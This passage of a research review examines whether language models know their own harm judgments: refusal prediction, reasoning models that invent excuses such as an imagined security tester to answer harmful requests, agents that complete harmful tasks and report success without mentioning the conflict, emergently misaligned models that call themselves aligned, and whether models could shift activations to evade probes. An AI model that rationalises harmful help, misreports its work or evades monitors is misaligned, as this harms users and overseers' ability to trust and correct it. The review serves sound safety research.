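| Llama 405B | 79.1% | 76.3% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

One of these numbers can be checked, since Gondil separately states that 80% of GPT-5.2's errors had the top rating.

Gondil proposes sending low-confidence predictions to a human reviewer. For Sonnet 4.5, the reviewer would check about 15% of predictions and find about two-thirds of the errors. For GPT-5.2, the reviewer would check 13% and find only a fifth of the errors, not much better than picking predictions at random. For Llama, picking at random would find more errors.

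Llama's confidence was worse than chance even though its d′ was high. This is possible because d′ depends only on the predictions, not the confidence ratings, and Llama's errors were nearly all of one kind. Suppose it refused 370 of 1,000 requests and predicted all of those refusals, but also predicted refusal for 200 of the 630 requests it answered. Its predictions would be right 80% of the time. If it gave the top confidence rating to 94% of its predicted refusals and 59% of its predicted answers, its type-2 rates would be 0.75 for correct predictions and 0.94 for wrong ones, as in the table. Its confidence would mostly reflect which prediction it had made, and all its errors would be predictions of refusal, which it rated more confidently.

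The published figures for Llama are slightly inconsistent. Its d′ and criterion imply that it predicted refusal for 22% of the requests it answered, but its 68.7% accuracy on the requests it consistently answered implies about 31%. Using 31%, its d′ would be nearer 2.8, which is still high, and its bias towards predicting refusal would be just as strong.

A single threshold gives only one point on the type-2 ROC, and the lower ratings might further separate right predictions from wrong ones. A proper estimate of meta-d′ also needs separate rates for predicted refusals and predicted answers. A very rough estimate is possible for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, because their errors seem to have been fairly evenly divided between the two kinds of prediction. If we assume their ratings are equally good for both kinds, the M-ratio is about 0.85 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.2. M-ratios ranged from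 0.65 to 0.90 on the ordinary two-choice tasks described earlier, so GPT-5.2's confidence ratings for its refusal predictions look unusually poor.

One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 behaved less consistently. It treated the three wordings differently for 75 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. If a small change of wording unpredictably reverses the reply, even a sensible prediction can be confidently wrong. Still, a model that knows its own behaviour well should be less confident about such requests. The estimate for Sonnet 4.5 is also based on only about 39 errors, 13 of them made with top confidence, so a few different replies would change it noticeably.

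### Predicting refusals from the outside

A model could predict its own refusals without access to its activations, by reading the request, recalling what AI assistants usually refuse, and predicting the same for itself. Gondil did not test how well an outsider could predict the same refusals.

A separate classifier can predict some of a model's refusals from the text of the prompt alone. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained classifiers on 10,000 questions from the website Quora to predict whether an early version of ChatGPT would refuse them. The best was right 76% of the time, and a simple one based on words and short phrases was right 74% of the time. Always guessing that ChatGPT would answer would have been right about 69% of the time, because that is the share of the tested questions it answered. The classifiers' accuracies can't be compared with Gondil's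 because the questions were quite different.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, provide the missing comparison for other kinds of behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models from six companies to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under various conditions, then measured how often the models did so. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. When they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation with their own behaviour was 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of 0.35 with a model's behaviour.

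Asking models about themselves mainly made their predictions more flattering. When they were not shown the test items, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A similar bias could explain why Sonnet 4 and Llama predicted they would refuse requests they then answered, though GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did not show this tendency.

These results concern average behaviour across many situations, and a model may have more information about a single reply it is about to give. The evidence for this is mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training each of two small models to predict its own behaviour worked no better than training it to predict the other's. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other companies'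 models did, even when those models were stronger.

Even if a model predicted its own refusals better than outsiders could, this would not necessarily show that it monitors its own judgment of the request. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model could internally work out its reply, using information that outsiders lack, and then check whether that reply is a refusal.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried a harder version of the task, which was to write questions that Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse. Every question asked for a negative opinion about a real institution. When Opus 5 wrote questions that it expected to find difficult, it refused 22.5% of them at least once in four attempts. When another model wrote the questions after seeing examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered, Opus 5 refused 70%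 at least once in four attempts.

Jordan concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly. But the other model's success rate fell to 22.8% when Jordan had it cover a wider range of institutions and accusations, so the choice of subject may explain much of the difference. Writing a question that one would refuse is also harder than recognising such a question.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could ask Sonnet 4.5 to predict GPT-5.2's refusals on Gondil's 900 requests and GPT-5.2 to predict Sonnet 4.5's, then compare these predictions with each model's predictions about itself and with those of a text-only classifier.

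### What counts as a refusal

The ranking of the models depends on the definition of refusal. In the main analysis, Gondil counted partial refusals, such as declining one part of a task and offering help with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. Llama's hardly changed, and at 79.7% it was higher than GPT-5.2's. The Claude models' accuracy also fell by at least 15 percentage points. Gondil says that the main findings hold under both definitions, but this is doubtful for any comparison between GPT-5.2 and Llama.

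The word "refuse" in the question is part of the difficulty, because a model that expects to give safety advice instead of instructions could reasonably answer yes or no. Llama's replies tend to be clear refusals or clear answers, so its predictions score about the same under both definitions of refusal. A better question might ask the model to choose between full help, partial help and no help, and researchers could then classify the reply the same way.

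Reuter and Schulze (2023) had planned to sort ChatGPT's replies into two groups, but they found a continuum and ended up with eight categories. Of the 646 replies they counted as refusals, 346 were outright rejections and 215 answered a related but more acceptable question. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Han, Jeon and colleagues found that open models often refuse briefly and explicitly, while closed models are more likely to warn the user and suggest something safer. They count either kind of reply as a refusal if it withholds usable harmful help.

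Some refusals come from a separate safety filter rather than the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that such a filter blocked 2% of requests. A researcher who counted those blocks as refusals would mark the model wrong whenever it predicted that it would answer a blocked request, even if it would have answered without the filter.

Predicting a refusal is different from judging harm, however researchers define refusal. A model may correctly expect to refuse a harmless question about a company because it avoids giving opinions, or to help with a harmful request because it has done so before. Reblitz-Richardson, like Zhao and colleagues, found that models also represent harmfulness and refusal separately in their activations. Gondil's harm ratings are closer to a stated judgment of harm, but the paper uses them mainly to look for the causes of prediction errors. Higher ratings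 were weakly correlated with more errors (0.27).

### Recognising harm and helping anyway

A model can also describe a request as harmful and then answer it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied this in nine open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers had built these by further training existing models on subjects such as mathematics and code. The nine included several versions of s1, two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and reasoning models from Microsoft and Nvidia.

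Yong and Bach sent the reasoning models 313 harmful requests from StrongReject, a public test set. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. Even a mostly unhelpful answer counted as unsafe if it contained one useful detail.

Yet when Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether the requests were safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The models could therefore state the right verdict on requests that they often helped with. Because every request was harmful, this result does not measure how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

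The models' reasoning shows how some unsafe answers came about. When asked for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested it. Other models reasoned that a request was hypothetical, educational or for a story. Such reasoning preceded roughly 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model.

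In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. That figure is partly a result of how the cases were chosen, because Yong and Bach instructed GPT-5 to look for reasoning in which the model clearly understood the harm and then found an excuse.

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for classifying such reasoning, distinguishes between a model that admits a request is harmful but decides to answer anyway and one that argues the request is not really harmful. The final judgment conflicts with the model's behavior only in the first case. The model that imagined a security professional seems closer to the second.

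Yong and Bach's analysis suggests that excuses change a model's judgment of harm. They measured one s1 model's activations before and after a sentence containing an excuse, along one direction for how harmful the request seemed and another for willingness to comply. In 102 examples, such a sentence lowered the harm score by an average of 2.9 and raised the compliance score by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, neither score changed by more than 0.2 on average. Steering the activations back towards seeing the request as harmful after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

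A model's verdict could therefore depend on when researchers ask for it, as with some of the jailbreaks described earlier. The harm score may have fallen simply because the activations reflected the new text, but the steering result suggests that the change affected the answer.

A model can give a safe answer even after reasoning that contains an excuse. Yong and Bach retrained the s1 model with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, and its rate of unsafe answers fell from 80% to 5%. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse.

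In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that some models that help with harmful requests still judge those requests harmful when asked, while others have largely lost that judgment.

The most detailed comparison of judgment and behaviour comes from agents that operate a computer for a user. In one task from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In a harmless version, the water is at 32 °C.

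Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models that reasoned first chose to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones (a d′ of roughly 2.3 to 3.2). But when acting as agents, the same models completed 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had chosen to stop when asked. This is much stronger evidence than the StrongReject result because the study includes harmless versions and matches each verdict to an action.

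In more than 80% of its harmful bookings, one version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote down the conflict before confirming, then usually reported success without mentioning the conflict. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed at most 3.6% of the harmful tasks, but in most settings they also left many of the harmless ones unfinished.

The separate question may have made the harm easier to see because it showed the model all the relevant pages at once. Zhou and colleagues therefore also paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before the final click and asked whether it should go ahead. The model said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the warning about the person was on the site record in front of it, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the warning in an email several screens earlier. Asking the question reduced harmful confirmations by about 5 percentage points without reasoning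 and 12 with it. In many of the apparent contradictions, then, the model may have been able to recognise the harm when shown the evidence together but was no longer taking it into account when it acted.

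## Whether models that behave harmfully describe themselves as harmful

Nearly all ordinary assistants behave fairly well and describe themselves as harmless, so they are a poor test of whether models describe their own character accurately. Researchers therefore make harmful models deliberately, by fine-tuning them on narrowly harmful data such as code with security holes. These models often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the values its developers wanted it to have.

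The researchers then ask the model about itself without showing it any of its own replies. The training data contain bad code or wrong answers but no statements about the model. If the model now rates itself as harmful, it did not copy that description from the training data or infer it from the conversation.

Finally, they retrain the model on good data, and its self-description returns to normal along with its behaviour. Any fine-tuning might disturb a model's self-description, but that alone wouldn't explain the recovery.

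### GPT-4.1 before and after

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, applied this design to the full, mini and nano versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained one copy of each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then retrained each copy on the same questions with correct answers or the same tasks with secure code. Including the three originals, this gave 15 models.

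The behaviour test used 320 provocative prompts, such as a request to explain how to forge a diploma. Each model answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 1 to 5 for harm, and only the most harmful reply to each prompt counted.

To measure self-description, they used four formats. The model chose between "harmless" and "harmful", rated itself from 0 to 10, or rated its agreement with a statement about itself from 1 to 5. In the fourth format, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used. They averaged the four results. Both measures in this table run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

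| Model | Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Original | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| | Wrong trivia → retrained | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| | Insecure code → retrained | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Mini | Original | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| | Wrong trivia → retrained | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| | Insecure code → retrained | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Nano | Original | 0.07 | 0.06 |
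| | Wrong trivia → retrained | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |
| | Insecure code → retrained | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.31 |

All six harmful models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models rated themselves. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79. Retraining the full-size model brought both measures most of the way back to their original levels.

In the smaller trivia models, retraining reversed much more of the change in self-ratings than in behaviour. It removed 20% of the rise in nano's measured harmfulness but 81% of the rise in its self-rating. For mini, the figures were 15% and 56%. A developer who relied on self-ratings to check the retraining would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on both models.

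Scoring only the worst of ten replies may make this gap look larger than it is. A model that replies harmfully 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten replies. If retraining made harmful replies rarer without eliminating them, nano's low self-rating might fairly describe its typical reply. Scores for individual replies would help settle this.

### Why the correlation doesn't vouch for any one model

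The more harmful models tended to rate themselves as more harmful (correlation 0.79), but a particular model's self-rating can still be far off. The trivia-trained mini and the retrained trivia nano both had a measured harmfulness of 0.60, but they rated themselves 0.59 and 0.17. Among the three models trained on insecure code, mini was the most harmful and gave itself the lowest rating. After retraining, it rated itself as more harmful even though its behaviour had improved.

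Much of the correlation comes from the extremes. The three original models are near zero on both self-rating and measured harmfulness, and the three harmful trivia models are near the top on both. Among the other nine, the rank correlation is only about 0.21. Leaving out extreme cases lowers almost any correlation, and nine models is a small sample. But these nine are the partly harmful and partly repaired models, which a developer would be unsure about. Six of them had self-ratings between 0.17 and 0.31, with measured harmfulness ranging from 0.21 to 0.60.

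A rank correlation also ignores the size of the ratings. If every model rated itself at a tenth of its measured harmfulness, the correlation would be perfect, but the most harmful model's self-rating would be only 0.08. A self-rating of 0.59 is also not necessarily accurate when the measured score is 0.60. The measured score averages the worst replies to provocative prompts, while the self-rating averages answers to four kinds of question, so there is no reason to expect the two to match.

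A developer can learn more from a model's self-rating by comparing it with the rating the model gave before fine-tuning. A jump from 0.00 to 0.59 is a good reason to investigate. A small change, or a return to a low rating, is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

The most serious problem for self-reports is that some models behave harmfully but don't describe themselves as harmful. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Each model read descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and chose the one that it judged closer to its own values and typical behaviour.

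The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and advice on extreme sports chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of runs. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice never chose it, although they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of test prompts respectively. The researchers call the first group "coherent personas" and the second "inverted personas".

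The insecure-code model's choice is easier to defend than those of the security and legal models. If all prompts were equally risky, it could reach its 65% by giving a harmful reply only one time in ten, and a model that is harmless nine times in ten does resemble the aligned system more. This defense doesn't work for the security and legal models, which by the same measure were about as harmful as the coherent personas, whose figures ranged from 87% to 93%.

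The inverted personas did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), their ratings averaged between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. When a model has to choose between two descriptions, a shift like this changes its choice only if the shift is large enough to cross a threshold. A researcher who used only the two descriptions would have missed the warning sign in the ratings.

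The researchers also showed each model one of its own replies next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. When its own reply was very harmful, the risky-finance model chose it 99% of the time, the sports model 93% and the medical model 88%. The insecure-code model chose its own reply only 14% of the time when it was very harmful, but 97% of the time when it was harmless.

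In this test, the alternative to a model's own reply always had the opposite level of harm, so a model could claim all its harmful replies without recognising its own writing, simply by picking the more harmful text every time. The insecure-code model picked the harmful text 14% of the time when it was its own and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, these figures give a d′ of 0.80, so the model did separate its own harmful replies from others to some extent, but it had a very strong bias against claiming harmful text.

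The researchers partly repeated the study with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Picked the harmful reply when it was its own | Picked the harmful reply when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 95% | 90% | 41% |
| Extreme sports | 81% | 81% | 41% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% | 43% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 12% |
| Bad security advice | 10% | 30% | 29% |
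| Bad legal advice | 14% | 41% | 35% |

The same three datasets produced models that described themselves as misaligned, so the split isn't unique to Qwen. It is less sharp, though, and the security model picked the harmful text equally often whether or not it had written that text. Each figure in the last column of the first three rows is based on only six to eight replies. If the models did recognize their own text, they could have done so by its style, because the original Qwen model wrote the alternatives.

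None of the fine-tuned Qwen models was good at predicting how harmful its individual replies would be. They predicted too much harm for replies that a judge found harmless and too little for those it found harmful. Seeing the reply first helped only a little. The coherent and inverted personas made much the same errors, so a model that correctly describes itself as misaligned isn't necessarily better at identifying its harmful replies. The researchers note that these errors could be regression to the mean, since even a model that always predicted a moderate score would make them.

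### What the activations add

The Qwen study also compared the model's self-descriptions directly with its activations, which few studies have done. The researchers computed one activation direction from harmful and harmless replies, and another from answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned or aligned.

Linear probes predicted harmful behaviour with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95, and self-assessment with an AUROC above 0.9 from the eighth layer on. But the probe directions for the two properties were nearly perpendicular in every model, and a probe trained on one property did not reliably predict the other. The researchers conclude that the models encode the two independently, which would explain how a model can behave harmfully without describing itself as harmful, or the reverse.

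That conclusion is plausible but goes a bit beyond the evidence. The directions were nearly perpendicular in the coherent personas too, so their being perpendicular can't be what makes a persona inverted. The two directions also come from very different text, since one separates long replies to provocative prompts and the other separates answers such as a number or the word "aligned". Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular unless they have something specific in common, so these two could be perpendicular even if one internal state influenced both kinds of answer. It would be better to read the activations at the same point in the same conversation, for example just before the model answers a question about itself, and test whether they predict how harmful its replies are elsewhere.

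The directions for harmful behaviour were also fairly similar across the two groups. The medical model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the security and legal models. These models therefore seem to represent harmful replies in similar ways but describe themselves differently.

### Access to an internal state, or an answer in character

When a model's self-rating matches its behaviour, the model may have some access to whatever makes its replies harmful. But it may also have taken on a character and be answering questions about itself as that character would.

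*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind the second possibility. A language model learns to simulate many characters from the text it first trains on, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the Assistant to give dangerous advice makes a malicious character more likely, because someone who does one bad thing is more likely to do others. If a user asks such a character whether it is harmful, it may well say yes. The model doesn't need any information about its own activations to give that answer.

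When Vaugrante and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 models trained on wrong trivia answers what they would do without supervision, some of the answers sounded like a stock villain's, including creating chaos and taking over the world. These aims are common in stories, but nothing in a set of wrong trivia answers suggests them.

OpenAI found "misaligned persona" features in GPT-4o, which are directions in the model's activations that become more active in emergently misaligned models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore alignment.

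These features make the two explanations harder to distinguish. If the same feature causes both the harmful replies and the villain's self-description, then the self-description is an answer in character, but it also depends on the internal state that makes the model harmful. That would be enough for someone who only wants a warning, as long as the feature keeps affecting both.

Models with inverted personas behave harmfully but evidently don't describe themselves as harmful. The Qwen study suggests that their training strengthened the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. A malicious character might also lie and claim to be good. The persona explanation is therefore compatible with a harmful model describing itself as either harmful or good. It would be more convincing if it predicted which datasets produce each kind of model, but the researchers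 could not say what distinguishes the two groups of datasets.

Training can also change how a model describes itself without much effect on how it behaves. In a further experiment with the three datasets behind the coherent personas, the researchers first trained Qwen on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then on the harmful advice. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the advice alone, but gave harmful replies about as often.

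*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, a very small adjustment to the weights, was enough for a model to describe a behaviour it had learned, and that adding a single steering vector could reproduce the effect. The representations involved were specific to each domain. This fits the finding that self-descriptions are reliable after some kinds of training and not others, and it gives little support to the idea that models have a general ability to monitor their own behaviour.

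Harmful training may also leave a model without a stable character. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer. After harmful training, most gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. Most also became little better than chance at distinguishing their own news summaries from another model's.

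Tagade and colleagues tested whether a confused identity contributes to harmful behaviour by training models to identify their own summaries using random labels. Adding this training to harmful fine-tuning made two open models more misaligned than harmful fine-tuning alone. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, by Costa and Vicente, similarly proposes that harmfully fine-tuned models lose some of their ability to keep characters consistent.

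If this is right, an average self-rating of 0.59 might combine answers from several characters instead of measuring one. This explanation fits less well with the Qwen models that called themselves misaligned almost every time, though a model could be consistent about its values while being confused about its name. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code is also puzzling, because it identified itself correctly in Tagade and colleagues' test but rated itself as fairly harmful in the study by Vaugrante and colleagues. Evidently, a model can answer "Who are you?" normally and still describe itself as harmful when asked.

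None of these experiments can distinguish the access explanation from the character explanation, because they only measure how the model describes itself after training. Distinguishing them requires changing an internal state directly and checking whether the self-description changes to match.

### Ordinary models

All of these models had unusual training, and the differences between them were large. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether self-descriptions also predict the smaller differences between ordinary assistants. Earlier studies had used human personality questionnaires, which may not suit language models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times.

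The answers were highly consistent and fell into five traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same traits. The correlation between a model's self-description and its human ratings averaged 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

The trait closest to this report's subject is guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. Its correlation was −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16). Human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other trait, and a correlation of up to 0.78 would have been possible, so unreliable ratings can't explain this result. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Only verbosity showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, but its interval also included zero.

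The prompts weren't designed to elicit serious harm, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary models misjudge how harmful they are. It does suggest that we shouldn't use self-descriptions to rank assistants from different companies by how cautious they are. The results probably differ from those for GPT-4.1 in part because Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after a drastic change, whereas Contreras compared models whose developers may have trained them to describe themselves in different ways. If so, the same rating could mean different things in different models.

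Contreras also found that self-descriptions of one trait, responsiveness, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. This calls for some caution about the GPT-4.1 results, because a language model graded all the replies. Grading errors are unlikely to account for those results, though, since the change from harmless answers to open bigotry and incitement to violence doesn't take subtle grading to detect.

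Models' answers can match their behaviour better when the questions are more specific. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, instead of whether they were cautious in general. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), and calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour within each model, which avoids comparing the self-descriptions of different companies' models.

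When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behavior across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions). General personality questions predicted almost nothing. But within one conversation, a model's answers about itself can influence how it then behaves. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall.

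On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both arrangements (−0.59 and −0.66). Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to give more stereotyped answers. Reports this reliably wrong still contain information about behaviour, but readers can use it only after checking the behaviour separately.

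## Whether a report is caused by the state it describes

A model's description of itself can match its behaviour or activations without depending on them. Experiments can test for dependence by changing the activations. Most of these experiments use harmless content, such as the idea of bread, but they show what a similar test of harm judgments would need.

### What counts as introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a report to meet four criteria before it counts as introspective. The examples of failure in this table are invented:

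| Criterion | Requirement | A report about harm that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | The model says it sees a request as harmless, but its activations represent the request as harmful. |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed. | The model says it takes bomb threats seriously because its training taught it to say so. |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text it has already written. | The model rereads its own refusal and concludes that it must have judged the request harmful. |
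| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the fact about its state before reporting it. | A harm signal makes the word "harmful" more likely, and the model completes "I am thinking about something" with it. |

A report can be accurate but ungrounded. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it was trained to say so, without examining its own structure. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it.

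Most questions about harm don't ask for introspection. For example, "Is this request harmful?" is about the request. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes a comparison with sentiment, where a model's activations determine whether it calls a sentence positive, but nobody concludes that the model is introspecting. A verdict on a request therefore mainly needs accuracy and grounding. All four criteria matter when the question is about the model's own state, such as whether it meant to write a harmful reply.

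### Accurate reports that bypass the state

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to report signals they could measure exactly, such as how active a single neuron was at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports followed the true values closely on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's activity with a different value and asked again. For neurons in the later layers, the reports were unrelated to the new value unless the word was the last one before the question. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's usual activity from other information, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass.

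Overwriting the activity during training as well, and rewarding the model for reporting the new value, fixed much of the problem. The reports then followed overwritten values much better, without getting worse on natural ones. They also held up better on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the skill did not extend to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

Causal bypass could also explain why a model's verdicts on harm match a probe's output, if both follow only the wording of the request. The two would then probably disagree when that wording is misleading.

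### Learning to label one's own activations

In neurofeedback experiments, people see a live score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted the method to language models as follows:

1. They gave the model first-person sentences from ETHICS, a public dataset of moral and immoral conduct. In one sentence, a parent tells a crying baby that they love her, and in its immoral counterpart they tell her that they hate her.
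2. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence at one layer and projected the average onto a chosen direction, which is the same kind of weighted sum that a linear probe computes.
3. They turned each result into a label, such as 1 for high values and 0 for low ones.
4. They showed the model a series of sentences with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant.
5. They gave the model a new sentence and asked for its label.

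One of the directions came from a linear probe that the researchers had fitted to tell moral sentences from immoral ones, so it bears directly on moral judgment. The others were principal components, most of which had no clear meaning. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

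Llama-3.1-8B learned to report the moral direction faster and more accurately than the principal components, and it reported the early components better than the later ones. Overall, it performed well below an ideal observer. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what their activations contain.

The moral direction was the easiest to report, but it is also the one that least requires introspection, because anyone who read the labelled sentences would soon guess that the labels concerned morality. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the probe, which produces an arbitrary direction. When Llama models had to report labels from that direction, their accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, a simple classifier that used only the numbers representing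 each word before the first layer did about as well as the model.

These controls show that a model can succeed at the task without introspection. They are weaker evidence that the models can't introspect, because an arbitrary direction probably accounts for little of the variation in the activations, and Li, Xiong and colleagues had already found that models have difficulty reporting such directions. The original result is still useful for comparing stated and internal judgments, because the model's labels agreed fairly well with a moral direction in its activations, even if it chose them only by judging the sentences.

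Li, Xiong and colleagues also reported that models could shift their activations towards a requested label. In one version of that test, the model wrote a new sentence, so it could succeed by writing a kinder one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe computed a score from 0 to 100 from the model's activations. The model was shown the score and asked to raise it, but not told what it measured. The effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets, including ETHICS. On sentiment, the activations drifted in the same direction whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random.

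This is mildly reassuring for anyone who monitors activations for harm, since a model that could adjust its activations at will might evade a probe. But the probes were only 73% accurate on average, and a model might have learned more easily from a more accurate signal.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's experiments change a model's activations without changing the text. To get a vector for bread, for example, Lindsey took the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations while the model processed the question and answered.

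A reply counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one.

In one failed trial, after the concept "ocean" was injected, the model denied having any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The concept had affected the reply, but the model's statement about itself was wrong.

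To test whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking it unrelated questions that it normally answered no to. Yes answers did not increase. In signal detection terms, Opus 4.1 appears fairly sensitive to the injections but very cautious about reporting them. It had no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Combined with a hit rate of 20%, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of at least 1.

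### A habit of answering no

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. It found "gate" features, directions in the later layers that make the answer "No" more likely. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to its own kind of disturbance, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their usual activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

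The ability to detect injections appeared only after the later stages of training. Gemma's base model reported an injection in 42% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from each stage, false alarms disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after training on good replies alone.

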